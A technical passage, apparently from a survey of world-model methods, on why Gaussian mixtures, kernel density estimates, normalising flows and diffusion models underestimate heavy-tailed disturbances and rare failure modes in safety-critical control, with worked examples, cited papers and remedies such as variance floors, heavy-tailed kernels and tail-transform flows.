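Bishop wrote that a Gaussian mixture can approximate any density to arbitrary accuracy, and many textbooks repeat this. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation by Finite Mixtures of Continuous Density Functions That Vanish at Infinity*, call the claim a folk theorem and observe that people who cite it seldom make clear what kind of closeness they mean. They prove several precise versions. Two of them apply to a Student-t target and Gaussian components. As the number of components grows, one can choose mixtures so that

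- the largest gap between the two densities, over all x, goes to zero;
- the total area between the two density curves goes to zero.

The second result implies that the mixture's probability for any event approaches the true one. But closeness here is measured by absolute difference, and tail probabilities are themselves tiny. A model that gave zero probability to every disturbance beyond 20σ towards the wall would be off by only 0.000026 for that event, so an approximation "accurate to 0.0001" could still make this error.

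For any one distance, some mixture still gets the tail probability right to within 1%. But no finite mixture is accurate at every distance, because once the mixture is fixed, the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one grows without limit as the distance increases. *Approximation of probability density functions via location-scale finite mixtures in Lebesgue spaces* (2020) extends the theorems to more kinds of density, and *Approximation rates for finite mixtures of location-scale models and fast least-squares estimators* (2025) gives rates at which the error falls as components are added. Both use the same absolute measures of error.

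This is less of a problem for a controller with a known limit at a known distance, because its designer needs accuracy only up to that distance and some way beyond. A handful of components could in principle provide it. But the theorems show only that a good mixture exists, and the designer still has to find it through training.

### Learning a rare mode from few examples

Mixtures have a clearer advantage when the danger is a separate outcome. In the rare-mode example, a failure throws the vehicle an extra 20σ with probability 1 in 10,000 per step. The true transition distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians, which a network with two components could represent exactly.

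A log of 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of driving, has a (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 37% chance of containing no failure. If it contains none, a component at 20σ has almost no responsibility for any data point. The gradient of the loss with respect to z_k is then just π_k, so every update lowers the component's weight. Under plain gradient descent, the weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates. The weight left at the end therefore reflects how long the training ran, not how often the vehicle fails.

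Suppose the log contains one failure. Adding a component in the right place, with weight 0.0001, slightly lowers the average loss, by about 0.019 compared with the best single Gaussian. The component's shape affects the loss much less. A very broad Gaussian centred on normal driving, with width 20σ and the same weight, would give an average loss only 0.0003 higher. For a wall at 5σ, the first mixture gives a probability of about 0.0001 and the second about 0.00004, both far better than the single Gaussian's 0.0000005. Whether the network learns anything like either mixture depends on several details of training.

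**The likelihood spike.** If a component's mean sits exactly on one data point and its width shrinks towards zero, the density at that point grows without limit while the other components keep the loss on the remaining data finite. The NLL therefore has no lower bound. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* proves this for any set of observations. With 10,000 steps, each halving of the width lowers the average loss by 0.00007, however narrow the component already is. A lone failure is an obvious place for this to happen because there are no neighbouring points whose loss would rise as the component narrows. The model then predicts failures of 20σ and no other size. It still gives a sensible probability for a wall at 5σ, but it gives effectively zero probability to a failure that carries the vehicle 22σ.

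*A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) describes a milder form of the problem, in which training stops at a spurious optimum that has a high likelihood but no practical meaning. Such an optimum typically includes a component with a very small width and weight. But a real failure mode also has a very small weight, so an engineer who deletes such components as artefacts may delete the failure mode too.

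**Variance floors.** The common way to prevent collapse is to set a minimum width, or floor. *Mixture-Models* (2024), a software library for clustering, describes such restrictions on the covariances. Bishop's exponential for the widths keeps them above zero but sets no minimum, although *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks* (Hjorth, 1999) notes that it discourages collapse. The modeller has to choose the floor, and *Parsimonious mixtures of multivariate contaminated normal distributions* (2013) points out that the methods it reviews offer no rule of thumb. If a mode has only one training example, the floor becomes the predicted spread of the failures. For example, if real failures range from 15σ to 25σ, the one example is at 20σ and the floor is 0.5σ, the model puts nearly all failures between 19σ and 21σ.

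Hjorth went further and fixed the centres and widths in advance, so the network learned only the weights. This removes the spike completely. A designer who knows where a failure would lead can also put a component there, though its weight still has to come from data or from a judgment about the failure rate.

**Component collapse.** Training can also leave a mixture using only one of its components, or several nearly identical ones. Most papers call this mode collapse. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, measured it on data from two well-separated Gaussians, each producing half the points. Ordinary NLL training put almost all the weight on one component at a learning rate of 0.1, but found both at 0.01. On a harder task, where a network had to follow two crossing sine waves, the results were unstable at all three learning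 rates they tried.

Each of these modes made up half the data. A mode with one example in 10,000 provides a much weaker training signal, and the optimiser can easily reach a nearby solution in which one component widens by 2% to cover everything and the others divide up ordinary driving.

Chen and colleagues' remedy multiplies the gradient of each component's mean by σ_k²/π_k, so that components with little weight learn as fast as the rest. It reliably found both modes on their two test problems and converged up to ten times faster. It could also help with rare modes, but they didn't test any. One drawback is that if a component has weight 0.0001, dividing by π_k makes the update from the single failure in the log 10,000 times larger. On a small housing dataset, the method overfitted and had a worse held-out likelihood than ordinary training.

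**Weight decay**, a standard penalty on large network parameters, can make a model overestimate a rare mode or miss it. A mixture weight of 1 in 10,000 requires a gap of 9.2 between the raw outputs of two components, and if the penalty shrinks that gap, the model predicts failures too often. If failures happen only on ice, the network needs strong connections from the state to the mixture weights, and weakening them spreads the predicted risk from ice to dry road. The penalty can also outweigh the gain of 0.019 from moving a component out to 20σ, in which case the model never learns the mode.

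Validation data offer little protection against these problems. An engineer who stops training when held-out loss starts to rise can check how well the model predicts failures only if the held-out steps include some. If the log contains only one failure, the training and held-out data cannot both include one.

### Evidence from traffic forecasting

Self-driving cars have to predict where other road users will go, and *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes Gaussian mixtures as a de facto standard for this. Developers commonly avoid collapse with winner-take-all training. For each example, this updates the path of only the component whose prediction was nearest to the real path. The components, often 64 of them, then spread out to cover different manoeuvres.

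Wu and colleagues show that this turns the fit into something close to K-means clustering, which assigns each data point to its nearest centre. The components cover many outcomes, but their weights no longer show how likely each outcome is, which a chance constraint needs. The model may split one common manoeuvre among several components, or give a low weight to a path that drivers often take. Most systems also cut the 64 paths to five or six before planning, and if they keep those with the highest weights, they are likely to drop a rare manoeuvre. The standard accuracy scores hardly penalise this, because they measure only the distance from the real path to the nearest predicted one.

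Winner-take-all training hasn't ended mode collapse in practice either. In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) tested four models that jointly predict the movements of several road users on safety-critical interactions, such as which road user goes first. In some cases, the models failed to predict the correct interaction even just before it became inevitable.

Even a well-learned rare component can produce unrealistic predictions over several steps. If a simulator draws a new component at every step, a car can skid, grip and skid again within half a second. The network can prevent this if the state shows that the car is skidding and the mixture weights depend on it. Huang instead draws one component for the whole prediction horizon. This suits failures that last, such as a stuck valve, but rules out failures that begin or end partway through.

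### The VizDoom experiment

The best-known example of a mixture-based world model omitting a danger comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment in the video game Doom, where an agent must dodge fireballs. The agent scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100, and solves the task if it averages above 750. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, compressed each frame to 64 numbers, and trained a recurrent network to predict the next frame's numbers with a mixture of five Gaussians.

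The movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing could also make a fireball disappear after it had begun to form. The controller received the recurrent network's internal memory as an input, so training could find movements that pushed this memory into states that random play had rarely visited and where the model's predictions were wrong. A controller can exploit model errors in this way with any kind of predicted distribution.

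Sampling temperature can also remove fireballs. *How do Mixture Density RNNs Predict the Future?* (Ellefsen, Martin and Torresen, 2019) explains that temperature in a mixture has two parts, one that changes the weights and one that changes the widths. The trajectory generator in *Industrial Kinematic Trajectory Model (IKTM)* (2026) uses a typical rule. It divides the raw outputs z_k by the temperature T, which changes each weight to π_k^(1/T) before rescaling them to add up to 1, and it multiplies the Gaussian widths by T. At T = 1 the samples follow the learned distribution. At T = 0.1, a component with weight 0.2 next to one with weight 0.8 comes up about once in a million draws.

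| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the model could not switch to the component in which fireballs form. They call this mode collapse, but the network had learned that component, and the low temperature kept it from being sampled. Ellefsen and colleagues later trained five similar models on the same game and found evidence for this account. One component produced a disproportionate share of the fireball launches. When they drew every sample from a single component that did not produce explosions, fireballs approached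 the player and then hovered in mid-air or flew back to the monsters.

The experiment is good evidence that a policy can exploit a learned model and that sampling below T = 1 can remove important events, but it is weak evidence about tails because fireballs are routine in this game. Random play survives only 210 steps on average, so the training data were full of them. Nobody compared the model's probability of a launch with the real one, and the best temperature was the one that gave the highest score.

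Raising the temperature doesn't fix a thin tail either. With IKTM's rule and T = 1.15, the two-component mixture from the wall example gives a probability at 20σ that is 370 times higher than before, but still 100,000 times too low. The higher temperature also makes ordinary disturbances too large.

In the same experiment, the model also predicted the probability that the agent would die in the next frame. Death is improbable in any one frame, and Ha and Schmidhuber found it more stable to apply a cutoff than to sample from that probability, so the simulated agent died only when the prediction exceeded 50%. Under this rule, a frame with a predicted 1% chance of death never kills the agent in the model, at any temperature. If the 1% is correct, an agent in the real game would die 63% of the time over a hundred such frames.

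## Parzen estimators

Training can make a mixture lose a rare mode. A Parzen estimator, also called a kernel density estimate, has no components to train. It places a small bump on every data point and averages the bumps. The statisticians Murray Rosenblatt and Emanuel Parzen introduced the method independently, in 1956 and 1962. For residuals x₁, …, xₙ from one situation, the estimated density is

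p̂(x) = (1/(nh)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

The kernel K is the shape of the bump, usually a standard Gaussian, and the bandwidth h is its width. The estimate can reproduce skewness, sharp peaks and several modes where there are enough data.

For a transition distribution, the conditional version weights each logged step by its closeness to the present state and action:

p̂(s′|s,a) = Σ wᵢ K_h(s′ − s′ᵢ), with wᵢ = G(s − sᵢ, a − aᵢ) / Σⱼ G(s − sⱼ, a − aⱼ).

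Here K_h is the kernel scaled to width h, and G is a second kernel that measures closeness. To sample from this model, a simulator picks a logged step with probability wᵢ, takes its next state and adds a little noise drawn from K_h.

Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Kernel Imitation Learning for Continuous State Environments*, use this formula to imitate an expert from recordings alone. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, use it to check whether a system with unknown dynamics meets a safety specification. Their method doesn't require sub-Gaussian noise, and they give Cauchy noise, which has a tail index of 1, as an example.

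### Beyond the largest observation

With a Gaussian kernel, the estimated probability of exceeding x is the average of n Gaussian tails:

P̂(X > x) = (1/n) Σ Q((x − xᵢ)/h).

A few bandwidths above the largest observation x_max, the estimated probability of exceeding x is close to (1/n) Q((x − x_max)/h) if no other observations are near x_max. Here n is the number of observations, h is the bandwidth, and Q is the kernel's upper tail probability. The estimate therefore has the kernel's tail, whatever the true distribution. If the kernel is zero outside a fixed interval, the estimated probability is exactly zero once x is far enough above x_max.

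In a log of 1,000 steps (100 seconds of driving) from the vehicle beside the wall, the largest disturbance towards the wall is typically near 6σ. A common rule of thumb, h = 1.06 σ n^(−1/5), gives a bandwidth of 0.27σ, so 10σ is about 15 bandwidths past the largest observation. The estimated probability of a disturbance beyond 10σ is therefore below 10⁻⁵⁰, even lower than the single Gaussian's 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Such a disturbance actually happens about every 4,800 steps, or every eight minutes.

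About 19% of such logs contain a disturbance beyond 10σ, and the estimate is then usually about 1 in 1,000, five times too high. The estimate is almost exactly right when averaged over many logs, but an engineer has only one. *On tail inference in iid settings with nonnegative extreme value index* (Moriyama, 2024) gives the variance of the estimate as roughly P(X > x)/n when the bandwidth is small. The typical relative error is therefore 1/√(n P(X > x)), or about 30% when the log is long enough to contain ten exceedances on average. For a wall at 10σ, the log must be 48,000 steps long, or 80 minutes. Each doubling of the distance requires eight times as much driving for the same relative error.

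### Choosing the bandwidth

The usual criterion for choosing h is the mean integrated squared error, the average over possible logs of ∫ (p̂(x) − p(x))² dx. For a Gaussian kernel and a long log, it is approximately

1/(2√π nh) + (h⁴/4) ∫ p″(x)² dx.

The first term is the error from having few data points under each bump, and the second is the error from blurring the density. The rule of thumb minimises their sum, assuming p is Gaussian. For the true density in the wall example, the best bandwidth is even narrower, at 0.15σ, because that density has a sharper central peak than a Gaussian. Disturbances beyond 2σ contribute only about 0.1% of the integral of p″², so they barely affect the best bandwidth. Moriyama calls bandwidths chosen by such overall criteria unsuitable for tail probabilities.

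An engineer could measure the squared error in the upper tail alone. Sandbichler and Hell (2026), in *Data driven extreme value distribution estimation*, define such a criterion but note that there is usually too little data to restrict it to the far tail.

A narrow bandwidth also leaves an isolated bump at each extreme observation. With a tail index of 3, the largest disturbance is typically about a quarter larger than the second largest, which in the 1,000-step log is a gap of more than four bandwidths. Béranger, Duong and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory data analysis for moderate extreme values using non-parametric kernel methods*, call such bumps spurious and attribute them to smoothing by the same amount everywhere. However, a real failure recorded only once also leaves this kind of bump.

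Likelihood cross-validation appears better suited to tails, but with a Gaussian kernel a single point can determine the bandwidth h. The method leaves out each point in turn, computes its density from the other points, and picks the h with the lowest average NLL. A point at distance D from its nearest neighbour adds about D²/(2h²) to the total loss, so one isolated point can rule out any small h.

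The rare-mode example has 10,000 steps and one failure at 20σ, about 16σ from the nearest other step. At the rule-of-thumb bandwidth of 0.17σ, the failure alone would raise the average loss by almost 0.5. Cross-validation reduces this increase by widening every bump to about 0.6σ. Ordinary driving then looks 17% noisier than it is, and the estimated rate of ordinary disturbances beyond 5σ rises about thirtyfold. With a kernel that is zero beyond one bandwidth, h would have to exceed 16σ to keep the loss finite.

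Broniatowski, Deheuvels and Devroye (1989), in *On the Relationship Between Stability of Extreme Order Statistics…*, prove that for such bounded kernels, under mild conditions, the cross-validated estimate converges to the true density only if the random variation in the largest observation, and in the smallest, shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Gaussian extremes meet this condition, although convergence is still extremely slow. Power-law extremes do not, because their variation grows.

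A kernel with a heavier tail reduces the penalty on isolated points. *On Kullback-Leibler Loss and Density Estimation* (Hall, 1987) shows that likelihood cross-validation minimises the expected log loss if the kernel is suitable. Least-squares cross-validation avoids this penalty by estimating squared error instead. *Large Sample Optimality of Least Squares Cross-Validation in Density Estimation* (Hall, 1983) proves that it works under tail conditions only slightly stricter than finite variance. However, the method still chooses the bandwidth h mainly to fit the bulk of the data.

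*Robust Likelihood Cross-Validation for Kernel Density Estimation* (Wu, 2019) uses the likelihood for ordinary points and something close to squared error for extreme ones. *Robust Likelihood Cross Validation with rlcp* (Wu, 2022) demonstrates the method on 500 points from a two-dimensional distribution built from Student-t distributions with 5 degrees of freedom. The robust method gave narrower bandwidths than ordinary likelihood cross-validation and halved the mean squared error over a grid of test points, but it did worse in the tails. The lower quartile of the density over the grid was 0.00020 for the true distribution, 0.00016 for the ordinary estimate and 0.00004 for the robust one.

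### Wider bumps, heavier kernels and log scales

Three common remedies change the shape or width of the bumps. The table compares them on an idealised 1,000-step log from the wall example, in which the k-th largest disturbance equals the value that k disturbances are expected to exceed. The largest is 5.9σ.

| Distance to wall | True probability | Fixed Gaussian kernel | Variable bandwidth | Student-t kernel | Log scale |
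|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5σ | 0.0016 | 0.0011 | 0.0026 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 |
| 10σ | 0.00021 | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.00024 | 0.000004 | 0.00011 |
| 20σ | 0.000026 | below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50σ | 0.0000017 | effectively zero | below 10⁻³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |

**Variable bandwidths** use wider bumps where data are sparse. The version in the table first makes an ordinary estimate, then gives each point a bandwidth inversely proportional to the square root of the estimated density there. The largest disturbance gets a bandwidth of 3.7σ, which makes the estimate accurate at 10σ. But each bump is still Gaussian, so at 20σ the estimate is about 300 times too low.

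Another approach chooses a separate bandwidth for each distance x. Moriyama derives the best bandwidth for long logs, but the formula requires the power law's tail index and constant C, the same unknowns that make the tail hard to estimate. The estimated tail probability can also rise with distance, although a true one cannot. At x = 10σ with only 1,000 steps, the formula gives a bandwidth of 3.9σ. This is so wide that kernels centered on ordinary disturbances extend past 10σ, making the estimate about 30 times too high.

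Bandwidths based on gaps between points need similar care. Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026), in *When lookout sees crackle*, study an anomaly detector that sorted these gaps and set its bandwidth to the value just below the largest jump. They argue that this is unlikely to give a consistent estimate for power-law data, because some gaps never shrink, and they use an upper quantile of the gaps instead.

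**Heavy-tailed kernels** give the estimate a heavy tail by construction. If the kernel's tail is C x^(−α), then far beyond the data the estimate's tail is C h^α x^(−α). The Student-t kernel in the table has exactly the shape of the true disturbances, shrunk to a width of 0.27σ, so the estimate's tail has the correct power law but is too low by a factor of 1/0.27³, or about 50. This factor grows with more data because h shrinks as n grows, and it reaches about 3,300 with a million steps.

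Other kernels adapt their shape. Markovich (2016), in *Gamma-weibull kernel estimation of the heavy tailed densities*, uses a gamma-shaped kernel near zero and a Weibull kernel, which can be heavy-tailed, further out. *Nonparametric, data-based kernel interpolation for particle-tracking simulations and kernel density estimation* (2020) derives the kernel's shape from the data. On samples of 1,000 Cauchy values, this kernel tended to extrapolate past the extremes better than a Gaussian kernel did, but in two of 100 samples the calculation failed to converge because of values around 50,000.

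**Transformation estimators** estimate the density of ln X and convert it back to a density of X. *Local-likelihood transformation kernel density estimation for positive random variables* (Geenens and Wang, 2016) shows that a Gaussian kernel on the log scale is the same as a log-normal kernel on the original scale. Sandbichler and Hell describe this as a bandwidth that grows in proportion to x. In the table, which uses only the disturbances towards the wall, the log-scale estimate is within a factor of two of the true probability at 10σ. But the log-normal tail eventually falls faster than any power law, and at 50σ the estimate is about 400,000 times too low.

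Béranger and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with 2,000 observations. Log-scale estimates were systematically more accurate than ordinary kernel estimates on the upper 5% of the data. They were also about as accurate as a fitted generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for exceedances, except when that model was exactly right. The log-scale estimates still had lighter tails than the true distributions, possibly because of the Gaussian kernel. Béranger and colleagues intend the method only for values around and slightly beyond the observed range, which is a reasonable limit.

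Converting back from the log scale magnifies small errors near zero. When Geenens and Wang drew 1,000 values from an exponential distribution, their estimate was good away from zero but extremely rough close to it. They corrected this by fitting smooth curves to the log density locally. A world model's residuals centre on zero in everyday behaviour, so a modeller would need a similar correction or would have to use the log scale only for large residuals.

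### Too few neighbours

All these calculations assume 1,000 residuals from the same situation. Agrawal and colleagues point out that no state appears twice in a continuous space, so the conditional estimator has to gather them from logged steps with a similar state and action.

Suppose s and a have d components in total, each spread evenly and independently over its range. Count a logged step as a neighbour if each of its components is within 10% of the range on either side of the corresponding value in s or a. The share of steps that qualify is 0.2^d. A log of a million steps, or 28 hours of driving, then contains 40,000 neighbours if d is 2, but only 1,600 if d is 4, 64 if d is 6 and about 3 if d is 8. Seeing ten exceedances of 10σ requires 48,000 neighbours, so the log is too small even if d is 2. A wider definition of a neighbour would supply more data, but would mix steps on ice with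 steps on dry road.

Zhang and Soudjani prove that the error in their estimated transition probabilities shrinks as n^(−1/(3+d)), where d is now the number of components in the state alone. So reducing the error tenfold takes 100,000 times as much data for two components and 10 million times as much for four. As in the approximation theorems for mixtures, the error is an absolute difference, so it can be small even when the estimate misses a rare failure.

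*Adaptive Estimation of the Transition Density of Controlled Markov Chains* (2025) suggests reducing the number of dimensions first. This helps if the compressed state keeps the variables that predict the failure, but a method that preserves the largest variations in the log could easily discard a small change in wheel speed that precedes a skid. A modeller can also train a network to predict the centre and apply a Parzen estimator to the pooled residuals. This works well for the vehicle beside the wall, where disturbances have the same distribution everywhere. When the distribution varies with road conditions, pooling spreads the risk from ice over every road.

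### Keeping recorded failures

The Parzen estimator helps with safety mainly because it keeps every recorded failure in the model. In the rare-mode example with one failure in 10,000 steps, the pooled estimate puts a probability of 0.0001 around 20σ. This gives the correct probability for a wall at 5σ, whereas the single Gaussian's was 200 times too low. A mixture might also have learned the failure, but the Parzen estimate doesn't depend on training to find it.

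But the bump, like a very narrow mixture component, covers little more than the one example. At a bandwidth of 0.17σ, nearly all predicted failures lie between 19.5σ and 20.5σ. If the log contains no failure, the estimator provides no warning of one.

In the conditional version, the failure's weight also depends on how close the vehicle's current state is to the state in which the failure happened. If only three logged states are nearby and one is the failure, the model may predict failure a third of the time. Slightly further away, the same failure may have almost no weight, so the risk estimate the controller receives jumps between far too high and nearly zero.

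A Parzen estimator has to store the whole log to keep every failure. A planner that tries 1,000 action sequences of 20 steps needs 20,000 predictions per decision, and calculating each one directly means comparing it with every logged step. *Model-Based Policy Gradients with Parameter-Based Exploration by Least-Squares Conditional Density Estimation* (2013) uses a related estimator as its transition model, with kernel weights found by solving a system of linear equations. The paper lists robustness against outliers as one of the estimator's advantages, but this can be a drawback in a safety model because the few recorded failures are also outliers.

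## Flows, diffusion models and categorical latents

Gaussians, mixtures and Parzen estimates are all built from one or more bumps of a chosen shape. Many recent world models instead pass random noise through a neural network, which turns each draw into a possible next state. The network can produce skewed distributions and many separate outcomes, even in thousands of dimensions. But the noise is nearly always Gaussian, so the predictions have a fat tail only if the network stretches the rare large noise values far enough.

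### From noise to a next state

A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns a noise vector z into a prediction s′ = f(z; s, a). Because f is invertible, the density of any next state follows from the change-of-variables formula

p_θ(s′|s,a) = p_Z(f⁻¹(s′)) · |det J(s′)|,

where p_Z is the density of the noise and J is the matrix of derivatives of f⁻¹. Training can therefore minimise the NLL directly. Designers build f from layers whose inverses and determinants are cheap to compute. An affine layer, for example, replaces a component z_j with σ_j z_j + μ_j, and a network computes σ_j and μ_j from the other components.

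Flow matching works gradually. It blends a logged next state x₀ with Gaussian noise x₁,

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁,

and trains a network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from x_t and t, using squared error. To generate a prediction, a simulator starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the learned velocity back to t = 0 in small steps. Diffusion models are similar, though many of them add a little fresh noise at each step. In a world model, the network also receives s and a.

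### Lipschitz maps keep light tails light

A function is Lipschitz if, for some fixed number M, moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most M times that distance. In one dimension, its slope is never steeper than M. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a Lipschitz function of light-tailed noise is light-tailed.

The proof is short. Noise Z is light-tailed if E[exp(λ‖Z‖)] is finite for some λ > 0. The Lipschitz condition implies ‖f(z)‖ ≤ ‖f(0)‖ + M‖z‖, so for any κ > 0,

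E[exp(κ‖f(Z)‖)] ≤ exp(κ‖f(0)‖) · E[exp(κM‖Z‖)].

Choose κ = λ/M. The right-hand side is then a finite number C, and Markov's inequality gives

P(‖f(Z)‖ > x) ≤ C e^(−κx).

The tail of f(Z) therefore falls at least exponentially fast. With Gaussian noise it falls even faster, because an output further than x from f(0) requires noise larger than x/M.

The proof uses only the bound on ‖f(z)‖, so it also covers non-Lipschitz functions that grow at most linearly. This matters for affine flows, whose layers multiply one component by a function of others. Jaini and colleagues show that Real-NVP, Glow and similar flows give light-tailed output if the scales σ_j are bounded and the shifts μ_j are Lipschitz. Several of these flows originally used an exponential scale, which could produce heavy tails but made training on heavy-tailed data unstable, so the bounded versions are the usual choice.

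The theorem also covers many other designs. Networks made of linear layers and standard activations such as ReLU or tanh are Lipschitz. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2022) adds to this list spline flows, which are straight lines outside a fixed interval, and residual flows, which must be Lipschitz to be invertible. In flow matching, if the velocity network has Lipschitz constant L at every t, the map from noise to prediction has a Lipschitz constant of at most e^L.

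Jaini and colleagues tested the theorem by training Real-NVP on samples from a two-dimensional Student-t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. They measured tails with a coefficient that equals 1/α for a power law. They estimated it at 0.81 for the data and 0.15 for both the Gaussian noise and the trained flow, whether the flow had two, three or five blocks of layers. The exact values for the data and the noise are 0.5 and 0, so the estimates are informative only when compared with each other.

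A flow built from polynomials reached 0.81 in the same test, although Liang and colleagues prove that no polynomial of finite degree can turn Gaussian noise into a power law. The cube of a Gaussian variable, for example, has a tail that falls roughly like exp(−x^(2/3)/2), which is heavier than any exponential but lighter than any power law. The two results are compatible because a steep polynomial can approximate a power law over the range that a few thousand samples cover.

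### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes the limit of very large deviations and puts no upper bound on M, so it does not rule out a model that is accurate up to a wall at a known distance.

For the vehicle beside the wall, the ideal map sends each Gaussian value z to the disturbance with the same probability of being exceeded. Its slope must grow as follows.

| Disturbance | Gaussian value that produces it | Slope of the ideal map |
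|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 5σ | 2.94 | 5.6 |
| 10σ | 3.53 | 13 |
| 20σ | 4.04 | 28 |
| 50σ | 4.65 | 81 |

If a network follows this map exactly up to 10σ and then continues in a straight line, its tail probability is about 3 times too low at 20σ and 140,000 times too low at 50σ. A network with steeper slopes could follow the map further, but it has to learn those slopes from very few examples. In a log of 10,000 steps, only about two move the vehicle more than 10σ towards the wall.

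### Student-t noise

The most direct fix is to give the network fat-tailed noise. Jaini and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with Student-t noise and learned its degrees of freedom ν together with the network. In the test above, the flow's tail coefficient rose from 0.15 to 0.80.

This repair depends heavily on ν. Liang and colleagues show that if a smooth map and its inverse are both Lipschitz, the output has exactly the same tail index as the noise. Such a network therefore can't correct a wrong ν. Training by NLL also provides little information about ν. On five standard datasets, switching the more flexible of two flows from Gaussian to Student-t noise changed the average test log-likelihood by at most 0.04.

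Fat-tailed noise also makes the network harder to train. Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, argue that occasional very large inputs produce very large gradients, which are known to disrupt optimisation. They found the problem first in a simple regression task and then in flows.

A single ν is also too restrictive for most machines. A vehicle's sideways disturbances may be fat-tailed while its speed errors are nearly Gaussian, but Liang and colleagues prove that a flow with one ν for all noise components has the same tail index in every direction. They instead give each component its own ν, in a method developed for variational inference, which approximates a distribution whose formula is known up to a constant. For learning from data, gTAF learns all the ν values along with the network, while mTAF estimates them beforehand with a Hill estimator.

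Layers that mix the components can undo this. If one variable has a tail index of 2 and another has 4, their sum has a tail index of 2, because the first variable produces almost all very large sums. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (Han, Hwang and Chang, 2025) proves a general version of this for Lipschitz layers and points out that flows routinely shuffle their components. A controller that used such a flow could guard against extreme speed errors that never happen. mTAF avoids this by keeping Gaussian and fat-tailed components separate throughout the flow, which limits how the two groups can depend on each other.

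### Output layers that create the tail

Hickling and Prangle keep the noise Gaussian and add the tail after the last network layer. Their tail transform flow, or TTF, passes each component z of the network's output through

R(z) = μ + σ_R · (sign(z)/λ) · [erfc(|z|/√2)^(−λ) − 1].

Here μ and σ_R set the location and scale, and λ is 1/α. The function erfc(|z|/√2) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is further from zero than z. For Gaussian z, this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and raising it to the power −λ gives a variable with a power-law distribution. The output then follows a generalised Pareto distribution exactly on each side of μ.

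With λ = 1/3 and a scale that matches the far tail of the wall example, inputs of 3, 4 and 5 become disturbances of 4.6σ, 18σ and 90σ, so the network itself handles only moderate numbers. Each side of each component can have its own λ, which lets the tails differ by direction, and no later layer mixes them.

The tail index λ can be learned with the network, but this requires careful starting values. If λ starts too low, the inverse of R maps a large observation to a point where the Gaussian density is almost zero, and the calculation can overflow. TTFfix instead estimates λ from the data first, then keeps it fixed.

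Ideally, λ in a world model would depend on the state, because tails may differ between ice and asphalt. TTF uses a constant λ for each tail of each component. Hickling and Prangle tried letting λ depend on the other components and found this harder to optimise.

They also analyse COMET flows, an earlier method that passes each component through a logistic function and then gives it a generalised Pareto tail. For large z, the logistic function is about 1 − e^(−z), so the output grows like e^(λz). If z is Gaussian, the output has a lognormal tail instead of a power-law tail. COMET flows still often did well in experiments, which suggests that a lognormal tail can be close enough over the range of the data.

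### Student-t and Lévy noise in diffusion models

Diffusion models have a further difficulty with fat tails because they normally start generation from a Gaussian. Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, point out that heavy-tailed data stay heavy-tailed however much Gaussian noise one adds. Generation should therefore start from a heavy-tailed distribution.

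*Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (Pandey, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Gaussian noise with multivariate Student-t noise. This noise is generated in the same way as the wall disturbances, by dividing a Gaussian vector by √κ, where κ is a scaled chi-squared variable. The training loss is still the squared error of the denoised prediction, so the change needs little new code. On high-resolution weather data, the resulting model, t-EDM, captured extremes better than the Gaussian version.

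In the basic version, one κ scales the whole vector, so all components share a single ν, which the user must choose. When the model generates step by step, the noise added at each step has ν + d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of dimensions. When d is large, that noise is nearly Gaussian, so most of the fat tail has to come from the starting noise.

Denoising Lévy probabilistic models (DLPM) use α-stable noise instead of Gaussian noise. Sums of α-stable variables are also α-stable, which keeps the formulas for repeated noising simple. However, non-Gaussian α-stable distributions have a tail index below 2, so their variance is infinite. The disturbances in the wall example have a tail index of 3, which no α-stable distribution can match.

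Fassina and colleagues propose keeping Gaussian noise throughout but changing the distribution from which denoising starts. They add noise to the data until a statistical test no longer detects separate peaks, train a fat-tailed flow on the noised data, and use an ordinary diffusion model to remove the noise. The flow then has to learn only a simple distribution with one peak, but the modeller has to train two models, and the flow still needs the right tail.

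Their error bound for a diffusion model includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the noised data and the starting distribution. They state that a Gaussian start is inadmissible for heavy-tailed data because this term is infinite. That is true if the data have infinite variance, but the wall disturbances have finite variance, so the divergence is finite. If the diffusion model adds noise with a standard deviation of 80σ and the network has learned the denoising perfectly, starting from a Gaussian changes the probability of a 50σ disturbance by less than 1%. Learning the denoising is the harder problem in this example.

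### The signed logarithm

Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, leaves both the noise and the network alone and transforms the data. Before training, each fat-tailed component x becomes

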